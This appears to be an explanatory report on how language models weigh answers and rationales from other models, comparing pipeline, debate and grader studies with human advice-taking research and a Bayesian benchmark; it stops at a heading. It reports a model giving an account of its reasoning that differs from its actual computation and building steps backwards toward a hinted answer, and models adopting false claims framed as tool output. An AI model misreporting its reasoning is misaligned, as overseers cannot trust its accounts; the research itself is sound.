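# How language models weight rationales supplied by other models

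## How one model comes to read another's reasoning

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one short piece, or token, at a time. Developers now often connect several models, or several copies of one model, so that one reads what another wrote before giving its own answer. The model that reads is the *receiver*. The *supplier* is whatever produced the material, usually another model but sometimes a calculator, a search tool or a person. The supplier may give a *bare answer*, with no reasons attached, or include a *rationale*, which is any text that gives reasons for the answer, even a muddled argument for a wrong one. Researchers study how much this material influences the receiver, and how that compares with how much it should.

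*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) describes a hypothetical calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. The error is harder to catch than it looks because a quick check of the last digit would miss it. Suppose instead that a model supplies the answer and shows its working: 4 × 28 is 122, and 122 plus 15 is 137. The multiplication is wrong, but the addition is correct.

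### Where receivers meet rationales

In the simplest case, one model writes a draft and another reads it and writes the final version. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their experiments on this handoff in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. On one of their test sets, the reviewing model's prompt contains the question, some evidence, separate fields for a teammate's reasoning and answer, and an instruction to review and give a final answer. For the sum, the reasoning field would hold the line about 122 and the answer field would hold 137. Gong and colleagues also ran AFlow, a program that automatically searches for good ways of chaining model calls, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Both times it selected a design in which one model generates and another finalises. Larger designs have more links, each of which is still one model reading another's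 message.

In a debate, several models answer the same question separately, then read one another's answers and respond again, perhaps for several rounds. In the version that Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used in *Who Convinced Whom?*, each debater receives the question, its own previous response and the other debaters' previous responses. A debater that had correctly written 127 might find its own working next to two responses that both end in 137, and could then weigh how many debaters support each answer as well as their arguments.

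A *grader* is a model that judges whether another model's answer is correct or good. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested five ways of building graders, which it calls autograders, for open-ended tasks where simple automatic scoring is too crude and human marking costs too much. A grader's designers decide how much it sees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the transcript of a test run as the complete record, including reasoning and tool calls. A grader that receives the whole transcript of the sum 4 × 28 + 15 reads the line about 122 as well as the 137, and has to judge both, possibly without having worked out the sum itself.

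The last case involves agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools. An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the guide to its software kit for building agents, a subagent works in its own conversation and returns only its final message to the parent agent. The parent doesn't receive the files the subagent opened or its intermediate results. So the parent might read that the total is 137 and that the subagent has checked the multiplication, without seeing the multiplication itself. The kit scans the final message for text that imitates system instructions, but it doesn't check the arithmetic.

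### What the receiver has to work with

Everything a model reads goes into one *context*, the running text from which it computes its next token. The context can hold the user's question, the developer's instructions, the model's own earlier answer and another model's rationale, and the rationale can easily make up most of it. In a worked example from Anthropic's documentation, the user's request takes up 45 tokens and the first file the model opens takes up 2,400. A label such as "a teammate's reasoning" is also just text in the context, and the model learned in training how much weight to give it.

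The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a model writes 127 as "12" followed by "7", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.72. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) warns that the usual training of language models does not force this probability to match how often the answer is right. A receiver's probabilities measure which answers it favours, and it may give a high probability to a wrong one.

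The receiver's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers before it sees any advice. Kawada and Kellis measure it by asking the model the same question with no outside evidence in the prompt. Suppose the sum has only two possible answers, and the receiver gives 127 a probability of 75% and 137 a probability of 25%. The odds are then 3 to 1 in favor of 127. Researchers generally use the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in *logits*, so the preference for 127 is ln 3, or about 1.10 logits. If the two probabilities swap after the receiver reads the supplier's reasoning, the preference has moved by 2.20 logits. This scale is useful because evidence of a given strength should move every receiver by the same number of logits, wherever it started. Moving from 10% to 50% and moving from 50% to 90% are both shifts of 2.20 logits. Batra and colleagues measure influence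 this way, as the change in a receiver's preference between its own earlier answer and the one a peer proposes.

The probabilities do not show where a rationale came from. A rationale sometimes records how the supplier reached its answer, but not always. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in its computation estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. When given a hint about the answer to a harder problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hint.

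The same gap exists on the receiver's side. Batra and colleagues found that many of the changes debaters make after reading their peers are settled before the debater writes any new reasoning. In some experiments, the researchers choose the supplied answer themselves. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned wrong answers to one model and had it write plausible arguments for them. The line about 122 could therefore be the slip that led to 137, or text written afterward to fit it. A receiver cannot tell which by reading the line, but it can check the arithmetic by multiplying 4 by 28.

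### Three outcomes that a flip rate mixes together

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and so how far the receiver should move. If only the two candidate answers are possible, and the supplier is right nine times in ten whichever is true, its report of 137 should multiply the odds on 137 by nine. A receiver that started at 25% should therefore end at 75%, which discounts the advice only as much as the supplier's errors justify. A receiver that ended at 95% would be *overweighting* the advice, or changing its confidence more than the supplier's reliability justifies. One that ended at 35% would have stayed too close to its own answer, as people usually do in experiments on advice.

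The size of the shift alone does not show whether the receiver weighted the supplier's answer correctly. If the supplier is right only three times in four, the receiver should stop at 50%, and the move to 75% that was appropriate in the previous example is overweighting. A rationale can also be evidence in its own right. A receiver that checks the multiplication and gets 112 has good reason to reject 137, however good the supplier's record.

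Most studies count flips, cases in which the receiver's final answer differs from its first. Flips are a cruder measure than a shift in probability, but they are easy to count in any model, including those that do not expose their probabilities. A flip to a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the receiver overweighted the advice. The receiver that moved from 25% to 75% changed its answer from 127 to 137 and is now wrong, but it moved as far as it should have, given that its supplier is generally reliable. Conversely, a receiver that accepts all advice will appear to have good judgment as long as its suppliers are right.

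Sorting flips by their effect is a first improvement. A *harmful revision* is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading a supplier, and a *helpful revision* is a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, turn these into rates. Write *a*₀ for the receiver's first answer, *a*₁ for its final answer and *t* for the truth:

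- harmful revision rate = P(*a*₁ ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*)
- helpful revision rate = P(*a*₁ = *t* | *a*₀ ≠ *t*)

The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. If a receiver gets 90 out of 100 questions right on its own, a harmful rate of 10% turns nine right answers wrong, while a helpful rate of 50% corrects only five wrong ones. Neither rate counts flips from one wrong answer to another.

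The supplier may also have had nothing to do with a change of answer, because models change their answers when simply asked to think again. To find out how often this happens, researchers use a *reflection control*, a comparison run in which the receiver reconsiders its answer without seeing anything from a supplier. In a clean example, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer multiple-choice questions, and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then saw the question again with its own previous answer and a request to reconsider. A parallel run used the same prompt but added the other copies' answers.

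The model changed 47% of its answers when it could see its peers' answers and 37% in the control, when it could not. These were disputed questions, about a fifth of the total, so both rates would be lower on an ordinary set. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when the model saw its peers' answers, 1,342 also changed in the control and 1,094 did not. Another 581 changed only in the control. Seeing the peers' answers seems to have led the model to change some answers and keep others it would otherwise have changed, so the ten-point difference between the rates is a net effect.

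Hao and colleagues then singled out the 960 cases in which the model kept its answer in the control but switched to a peer's answer when shown it. Of these switches, 349 were helpful, 295 were harmful and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. Even this stricter count probably includes some switches that happened by chance. When the same prompt was sent three times on another test, 22% of pairs of responses disagreed, so a model that kept its answer once in the control might not have kept it a second time.

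The wording of the control also matters. On the same test, 9% of answers changed when the prompt neutrally asked for the answer again, and 17% changed when it asked the model to reconsider. The choice of model matters more. Without any peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on the disputed questions, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. A raw flip rate of 50% with peers would therefore suggest heavy influence on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but for Qwen3-Plus it would be lower than its rate without peers.

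Other groups use the same idea in their experiments. Batra and colleagues remove the peers' responses from each round of a debate and keep the number of rounds the same. Gong and colleagues keep the review step but put "N/A" where the draft would go. Using this as one of their checks, they report that a wrong draft makes receivers miss up to 32% of the questions they would otherwise get right. Qu and colleagues keep six simulated peers in the prompt but have them all say they are unsure, so the receiver sees peers but none of their answers. Receivers still changed 25% of their answers.

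### Which models the studies test

Much of the most closely related work uses small *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can run the models and examine their computations. Batra and colleagues test three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters each, and Qu and colleagues test four with 7 to 9 billion. These models are far from the strongest available, but researchers choose them because measuring a preference in logits, or blocking part of the computation to see what changes, requires access that companies rarely give to their closed models. Kawada and Kellis test a wider range, with twelve models from four families.

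Commercial models appear mainly in the studies that count answers. Hao and colleagues use GPT-4o, with the DeepSeek and Qwen models as further checks. Gong and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as their main receiver and repeat the work on four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. There is less evidence on the most capable closed models, and some of it is inconsistent. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false claim presented as a tool's output 14 times in 24 on one day in August 2026, and 7 times in 24 four days later. The experiment could not identify why the rate changed.

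The tasks are also narrow. Nearly all have a short answer that a program can check, because researchers need a known right answer to tell a harmful revision from a helpful one. The results therefore apply most directly to small and mid-sized models answering questions like the sum above, and less to a leading model reading another model's forty-page design review.

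## How people weigh advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how far people move their judgments towards advice, and have mostly found that they move too little. One leading explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A rationale supplies the adviser's reasons, so the human experiments are an obvious comparison for language models.

### The judge-advisor experiment

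*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the arrangement that most of this research uses. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), Sniezek and Buckley wanted to study an ordinary case that earlier research had missed, in which someone asks for an opinion but keeps the decision. Research on groups had treated every member as an equal partner, and research on individuals had left other people out. Sniezek and Buckley called the person who decides the "judge", but "decision-maker" is clearer because AI researchers also call grading models judges.

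In experiments on advice, the decision-maker forms an opinion alone, receives the adviser's opinion, and then gives a final answer. When real people act as advisers, they usually write their advice in another room and never speak to the decision-maker. Often no adviser is present, and the advice is a number from an earlier participant or a computer.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical advice experiment. He asked students for the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them each question again with their own guess and an advisor's, for instance 1905 from the student and 1830 from "advisor K", and asked for a final estimate. Students never learned why K had said 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so both guesses are more than thirty years out, but their average is 1867.5. Averaging works this well only when the errors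 fall on opposite sides of the truth, but that happens often enough to make a second opinion valuable.

The usual measure of influence is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone estimates that a jar holds 150 coins, sees an adviser's estimate of 163, and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 coins toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

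If the adviser comes from the same population as the decision-maker, and their errors are independent, the best general policy is to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers therefore usually read a lower weight as *egocentric discounting*, the tendency to give one's own estimate more weight than equally good advice.

The measure misses some kinds of influence. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and when people move away from the advice, researchers usually record a zero, which pushes the average up. It also misses changes in confidence. A decision-maker who hears 151 may keep an estimate of 150 and feel surer of it. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found in six experiments that the closer the advice was, the more it raised people's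 confidence, even when its weight was zero. In a language model, a shift in logits would capture such an effect.

### What an average weight can hide

An average weight of 0.30 could describe a person who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or one who adopts the advice on 30% of questions and ignores it on the rest. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why researchers should look at the whole distribution of weights. The difference matters because the second person may be picking out the good advice, whereas the first treats all of it alike.

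Yaniv's students seem to have responded in a mixture of ways. Their average weight on advice was 0.27, but they moved about 70% of the way toward the advice or more in 22% of cases, about 30% or less in 58%, and somewhere in between in only 20%. In a 2009 study that Love and colleagues discuss, Soll and Larrick found separate peaks at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that people switch between ignoring advice, compromising and adopting it.

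Love and colleagues saw the same peaks in their data but concluded that the peaks were not real. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display by moving a slider, received a machine's estimate, and moved the slider again. A participant trying to return the slider to its old position can easily land slightly to one side, which gives a weight below 0 or above 1. Researchers commonly round such values to 0 or 1, and in this study such values made up 26% of responses. Without the rounding, the peaks at both ends disappeared. Most participants seemed to move a fairly steady share of the distance toward the machine's estimate, at least for part of the experiment.

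This does not refute the earlier result, because only 4.6% of Soll and Larrick's responses fell outside the range. The tasks also differed. Love and colleagues had participants make the same kind of judgement about a hundred times and showed them the right answer after each, so they could settle on a policy. People who answer a few unrelated questions without feedback have less to learn from, and may well treat each question differently.

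### How much people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way to the advice. The true figure may be lower, since the pattern of results suggests that some studies that found smaller shifts were never published.

Information about the adviser made the most difference. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The gap between low and neutral is doubtful, because Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equal in their discussion even though the difference is statistically significant in their main model (p = 0.037). These figures also concern how good the adviser appeared to be. They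 could code the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of the effects.

The ideal weight of 50% assumes an adviser no better than oneself. An expert's advice should get more, so a weight of 48% for a high-quality adviser is probably too low. Even between equals, 50% is only an approximation. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight on advice for each of his students' answers, and the average was 44%, compared with the 27% the students gave.

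This discounting made the students' estimates only slightly less accurate. Taking the advice into account cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Raising every weight by 0.17 to correct the discounting would have cut it by only another 3 to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy changes little when the weight is near its best value, so most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all.

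People do not always discount advice, either. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) asked British family doctors to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in hypothetical patients, then showed them the result from an established risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator and their own judgement equal weight. They were experts working on a familiar problem, which is rare in this field, where many studies ask students to guess about dates or coins.

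### Why people favour their own estimates

One explanation for why people discount advice is *anchoring*. People start from their own number and adjust towards the advice, but stop too soon, so their final estimate stays too close to where they started. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, point out that people also discount advice they receive before seeing the task, when they have no number of their own to anchor on. Anchoring also fits poorly with the fact that people often either keep their original estimate or adopt the advice completely.

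Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they can recall more reasons for their own estimate than for the adviser's. The person who said 150 may remember counting the coins along the bottom of the jar and multiplying by the number of layers. Nothing comparable comes to mind in support of 163, so 150 seems better founded. If this is right, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more in support of their own view. In Yaniv's study, the more accurate half of the students did so, giving the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. But people who know more also have good grounds for confidence, so the result does not show that recalled reasons caused the heavier discounting.

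Wang and Du emphasize people's confidence in their own estimates, combined with a lack of trust in the adviser. They asked people to estimate the number of coins in photographs and to rate their own estimates and the advice. In their first study, the two ratings together accounted for about half of the variation in how much weight people gave the advice. Blurring the photographs lowered people's confidence and raised the average weight from 0.36 to 0.45. People gave a weight of 0.51 to advice from a trained adviser and 0.20 to advice from an untrained one.

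The evidence on trust is weaker than these numbers make it look. The trained adviser's estimates were more accurate, so the advisers differed in more than their descriptions. Participants also rated their trust after giving their final estimates, and someone who has just ignored advice has a motive to call it poor. Explanations based on confidence and trust also overlap with the one based on access to reasons more than the debate implies, because not knowing why an adviser said 163 is a good reason not to trust the number.

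*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) tests the access explanation more directly by comparing people who revised their own estimates with people who combined the estimates of others. Both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy, but those revising their own estimates often ignored the advice, while those combining others' estimates tended to average them. Neither access to reasons nor an inflated view of oneself adequately explained the difference. Taking away the information people had used to make their first estimates did not reduce the discounting.

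Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each question again with their own answer and another participant's. On two questions, the researchers secretly mislabelled the answers. Someone who had said 80 for Japan and 70 for Russia would see 70 as their own earlier answer for Japan, and 80 as the other person's. The participant's own reasons for saying 80 now supported the "advice". If people weigh estimates by the reasons behind them, they should have moved most of the way back to 80.

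People seem to favour whichever number is labelled as their own. The 84 participants who did not notice the swap gave the advice an average weight of 0.26, compared with 0.20 on ordinary questions. A weight of 0.26 would put the final answer for Japan at about 73.

Participants may have made up new reasons for the number they thought was theirs. To test this, Trouche and colleagues repeated the swap and asked participants to answer as quickly as possible, which should leave less time to invent reasons. The discounting was just as strong. But these participants still took 5.4 seconds per question instead of 6.3, which is enough time to think of a reason for a number. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against invented reasons than against recalled ones.

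Repetition also had an effect. In an earlier version of the experiment, the number labelled as the participant's own was one they had never seen, while the number labelled as advice was their real answer. The advice then received a weight of 0.39. People seem to favor numbers they have seen before, whatever the source, which may be an instance of the general tendency to believe repeated statements.

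People seem to weigh advice differently when they have their own estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had people estimate the calories in foods from other people's guesses. Participants who could not first form an independent view were less egocentric and more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Du's point that people still discount advice they receive before the task, unless the people who received advice first formed their own view as soon as they saw the task.

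Trouche and colleagues suggest that discounting advice is a sensible habit. Other people have their own interests and sometimes mislead, so it is safer to favour one's own beliefs until there is some sign that the adviser is competent or has a good argument. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues similarly that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but bring habits from a world in which too much trust can do serious harm. These arguments address why discounting might be useful, not which of the mechanisms above produces it.

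### Advice that comes with reasons

If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, then supplying a rationale should raise its weight, as Pálfi and colleagues explicitly predict. If they discount it out of caution, only a strong enough argument should overcome the default. The two explanations therefore make different predictions about bad arguments. Suppose an adviser estimates 163 coins and explains the number as fourteen layers of twelve, which is actually 168. A decision-maker who checks the arithmetic may reasonably think less of the adviser than if the adviser had given only the number.

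Some evidence supports the prediction. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which decision-makers discounted advice less when they could exchange arguments with their advisers. But in an exchange, unlike with a written rationale, the decision-maker can ask what the adviser counted, raise an objection and see how well the adviser answers it.

Research on algorithms is less encouraging. In the studies that Pálfi and colleagues review, people often gave a weight of 0.35 to 0.45 to algorithms they knew little about or that simply summarised other people's guesses. In two other experiments, which used evidence-based algorithms and told participants that the advice was good, the weights were 0.28 and 0.25. Participants in one of these experiments also received feedback on how their decisions turned out. The tasks differed too much for a clean comparison, and being told that an adviser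 is reliable is different from learning why it gave a particular answer. Still, a general assurance of quality does not reliably stop people from discounting an algorithm's advice.

Chatbots can explain each answer, and people know that a machine wrote the explanation. Schmitt and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot. According to Love and colleagues, participants' stated trust in the bot differed substantially from their reliance on it. A survey in which people call a chatbot's reasons convincing is therefore weak evidence that the reasons change their answers. A better test is to give people the same advice with and without its rationale and compare their final answers.

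The human evidence favours a modest version of the prediction. Arguments can persuade people who would otherwise keep their original answer, so missing reasons probably explain some of the discounting. Missing reasons cannot explain all of it, since people also discount numbers they had reasons to choose themselves. Giving advice more weight would not always be an improvement, because a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer also raises the weight people give the advice.

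### Confident advisers and poor advice

People tend to trust confident advisers more, and in a single exchange they have little way to check whether the confidence is justified. It is less clear how much confidence adds to the weight people give advice. Bailey and colleagues found only a few studies with usable data on advisers' confidence, and they expect its effect to depend on how accurate the adviser is and how uncertain the estimate is. Confidence is a useful guide only if the adviser is right more often when confident, which people can learn only through repeated exchanges.

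Love and colleagues studied what happens when a machine adviser earns people's trust and then becomes less accurate. At first, the machine's estimates were off by an average of 0.75 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the participants' own first estimates. Its average error then rose to 5 points before returning to its original level.

Participants gave the machine's advice a weight of 0.57 in the first phase and 0.32 in the second. On the first bad estimate, before feedback could reveal the error, the weight fell only from 0.59 to 0.50, so people mostly went along with an odd answer from a source that had been reliable. Once the machine's estimates improved again, the weight rose only to 0.46. Participants had become slightly better at the task and needed less help, but this does not explain the whole drop from the first phase, because their final estimates were less accurate than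 they had been then.

Studies often find that trust in an adviser falls quickly and recovers slowly. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, described how decision-makers form a reputation for an adviser. They found that when a good adviser becomes mediocre, people reduce the weight they give to the advice by more than they increase it when a poor adviser becomes mediocre. Love and colleagues suggest this happens because one very inaccurate answer contradicts the belief that an adviser is always close to the truth, while one accurate answer is compatible with the belief that an adviser is erratic. People may judge machines more harshly. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake.

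People still gave the machine's advice a weight of 0.32 in the bad phase, even though the machine was plainly worse than they were. Part of the reason may be social. Treffenstädt discusses a suggestion by Harvey and Fischer that people make a token move towards advice because an adviser who feels ignored may stop helping. This explanation is plausible between colleagues but strained when people are moving a slider towards a computer's estimate.

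A better explanation is that the advice was poor but still useful. The machine's errors were larger than the participants' own but centred on the truth, and giving a little weight to such estimates can cancel some of a person's own error. If the two sets of errors were independent and the participants' errors followed a bell curve, the best weight would have been roughly 0.3. Participants gave the advice close to that weight, and their average error fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.75. They made much poorer use of the excellent advice in the first phase, ending with an average error of 1.58 when simply copying the machine would have left 0.75.

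Yaniv came closer to testing useless advice in a later experiment. A computer generated the advice by adding or subtracting between 15 and 75 years from each participant's own estimate, so half of it pointed away from the truth. People gave this misleading half less weight than the helpful half, which suggests they could sometimes recall something relevant. They still moved 18 to 34% of the way towards it, depending on its distance and on how much they knew. Overall, the advice barely improved their accuracy. People can hardly ignore useless advice they can't recognise, and nothing about a date such as 1830 shows that a computer made it up.

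### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Almost all of these results concern numbers that people can average. Most experiments on models use questions with separate possible answers, which often can't be averaged. To give the advice a weight of 0.38, a receiver that first answers 127 and then reads 137 would have to answer 130.8, which is certainly wrong. The main argument for a weight of 0.5, that compromise cancels errors, therefore doesn't apply to the answer itself.

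Psychologists also run advice experiments with discrete choices, though Bailey and colleagues left them out of their meta-analysis. Treffenstädt explains that these experiments usually measure the share of decisions in which the final choice matches the advice. A precise estimate requires many decisions, and the measure, like a flip rate, cannot distinguish a person who was nearly persuaded from one who never considered switching.

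A receiver's probabilities supply the missing detail, but the weight-of-advice formula still can't be used. It divides by the distance between the initial estimate and the advice, and on the logit scale, complete certainty that the answer is 137 is infinitely far away. For models, egocentric discounting therefore corresponds to a shift smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

People remember their own reasons and usually see none of the adviser's, but a receiver may be in the opposite position. If a developer passes on the supplier's full working but only the receiver's earlier answer, the context contains detailed reasons for the supplier's 137 and none for the receiver's 127. The receiver can redo the sum, but it can't remember doing it the first time. If access to reasons determines weight, this arrangement should favour the supplier. In a draft-and-review system, the receiver may have no earlier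 answer, which makes it more like the participants who estimated calories from other people's guesses. People also favour a number because they believe it is theirs, but a developer can label any number "your previous answer" when passing it to a receiver.

Finally, people care about their ongoing relationships with advisers. Haran and Weisel argue that people take more advice from an adviser who has shown trust in them, which has nothing to do with the quality of the advice. A model has no such relationship to protect, although it learned from text by people who do. It also usually has no record of the supplier's earlier advice. Someone who has seen adviser K get two dates wrong by a century can discount the third, but a model that starts from a fresh prompt can do so only if the prompt includes those two errors.

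## How much weight a bare answer deserves, and how much models give it

The weight a bare answer deserves depends on how often the supplier is right and how sure the receiver already was. A researcher who knows both numbers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the receiver should be after seeing the answer, and compare that with what the receiver does.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The receiver gives B a probability of *p*, and then a supplier that is right with probability *r* says A. If B is true, the supplier has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − *r*. If A is true, the supplier is right, which happens with probability *r*. Weighting each case by how likely the receiver thought it was gives the new confidence in B:

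P(B | supplier says A) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The receiver is 80% sure of B, and a supplier that is 70% accurate answers A. The chance that B is true and the supplier is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The chance that A is true and the supplier is right is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. These are the only two possibilities, so the receiver's confidence in B should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 63%, which is still high enough to keep B as its answer. If the supplier had answered B, the receiver's confidence should have risen to 0.56/0.62, or 90%.

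The calculation is simpler in logits. The receiver's preference for B starts at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The supplier's answer subtracts ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and leaves 0.54, which is 63% again. The receiver should switch only if the supplier's answer subtracts more than the starting value, which requires *r* to be greater than *p*. A receiver that is 80% sure should not change its answer for any supplier that is less than 80% accurate. The answer of a supplier that is right half the time subtracts ln 1, which is zero, so it should have no effect.

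All this assumes that the supplier's accuracy is known. In practice the receiver has at most a claim about that accuracy, and if a claim of 70% is doubtful, the receiver should use a figure closer to 50% and change its confidence less. The formula also assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so that both are right on 60% of questions instead of the 56% that independence implies, the receiver in the example should stay 67% confident in B. Finally, the formula assumes that the receiver's own confidence is accurate, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

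### Advice from a model that did not exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, built an experiment around this benchmark. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In a second prompt, they told it another language model's answer and accuracy on these questions, and said that the other model had been trained on the same dataset. The first model could then keep its answer or change it.

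The researchers invented the other model and set its accuracy from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Its answer agreed with the receiver's, disagreed with it, or was missing, with "xx" in its place. Because the researchers told the receiver this accuracy, they could judge the receiver by the information it had.

The researchers also varied whether the receiver could see its own first answer. In half the runs, the answer stayed in the conversation. In the other half, they replaced it with "xx", so the receiver had no trace of it, although the researchers had recorded the answer and its probability. This can't be done with people, who remember what they said.

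These variations made 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, answered 2,000 questions in each. On separate questions of the same kind, it was right about 76% of the time, but its raw probabilities were too extreme. The researchers therefore divided its logits by 3.3, which best matched its confidence to its accuracy. This turned a raw probability of 98% into a confidence of 77%. The correction seems to have worked in the second round too, because when the model saw neither advice nor its first answer, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

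Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. These averages include trials where the supplier agreed or gave no answer. When the supplier disagreed, the rates were 39% and 85%. Gemma never changed a visible first answer unless the supplier disagreed. The averages imply that it changed a hidden first answer in about 12% of trials where the supplier gave no answer. This rate is the experiment's measure of ordinary inconsistency.

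Gemma sensibly switched answers more often when the stated accuracy was higher and less often when it had been confident. But it overreacted, mainly to disagreement. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule if the supplier disagreed, and 1.10 times as far if the supplier agreed.

In the worked example, confidence in B should fall by 17 percentage points, from 80% to 63%. If it fell 2.58 times as far, it would drop 43 points to about 37%, and the receiver would switch to A. That would be the right response to a supplier that is 87% accurate.

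That calculation is only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average of ratios from individual trials, and those ratios must vary widely. If the stated accuracy is 100%, confidence in B should drop to zero, so the receiver cannot overshoot and the ratio cannot exceed one. Suppliers with lower stated accuracy must therefore have raised the average. When a receiver starts out nearly certain, its confidence should hardly change, so a small excess produces a large ratio. For a supplier with 70% accuracy, Gemma's measured behaviour was more extreme than the illustration, as it usually switched answers unless it had been more than 96% confident.

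### Why a coin toss changed the answer

Kumaran and colleagues ran 10,000 questions per condition with Gemma's first answer hidden. When the supplier was 60% accurate, Gemma switched answers more often than not if its confidence was below 92%, although it should have switched only below 60%. When the supplier was 50% accurate, the threshold was 77%.

The last figure is the hardest to excuse. The task had two options and the prompt stated that 50% accuracy was random chance, so Gemma did not need to estimate or calculate anything to see that the supplier's answer was worthless. It still abandoned most of the answers it had held with less than 77% confidence, which would have been appropriate if the supplier had been right 77% of the time.

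Doubts about the supplier cannot explain why the model changes its answer so often, because doubt is a reason to change it less. The claim that the supplier had trained on the same dataset cannot explain it either. At most, that claim is evidence that the two models share mistakes, and a receiver that is more reliable than its supplier should then keep its answer more firmly. Chance plays only a small part. The researchers sampled the model's answers, but a confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of 98%, so repeating the question would seldom produce the other option. The invitation to change the answer also explains little, because it was present when the supplier's answer was "xx" and few answers changed then.

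A simpler explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the receiver favors whichever answer appears in its context. When "xx" replaced the receiver's first answer, the supplier's letter was the only answer there, so this tendency would produce many of the same flips without any special sensitivity to disagreement. But Gemma also overreacted when both letters were visible, and the ratio was still 2.0 after allowing for the confidence it gained from seeing its own answer. Its answers also varied with the stated accuracy, which would not affect a receiver that merely copied a letter. A pull toward the visible letter may therefore explain some of the overreaction, but probably not all of it.

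The switching points were also sharp. Just below them Gemma nearly always adopted the supplier's answer, and well above them it rarely did. A perfect Bayesian that always chose the likelier answer would also switch abruptly, at 60% for a 60% supplier and at 70% for a 70% one, so the sharpness isn't a fault in itself. The problem is that Gemma's switching points were much higher. A developer who saw only the final answers might not guess that one rule makes Gemma defer completely on some questions and not at all on others.

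The evidence that models overreact is stronger than the evidence that they overreact more to disagreement than to agreement. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their models do not show confirmation bias, the habit of giving extra weight to evidence for what one already believes. But confidence cannot rise above 100%, which limits how far a receiver can overreact to agreement. A receiver that starts at 80% and should rise to 90% can move at most twice as far as it should, while one that starts at 80% and should fall to 63% can move almost five times as far. Part of the gap between 2.58 and 1.10 could therefore come from measuring the changes in percentage points.

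### Attachment to a visible answer

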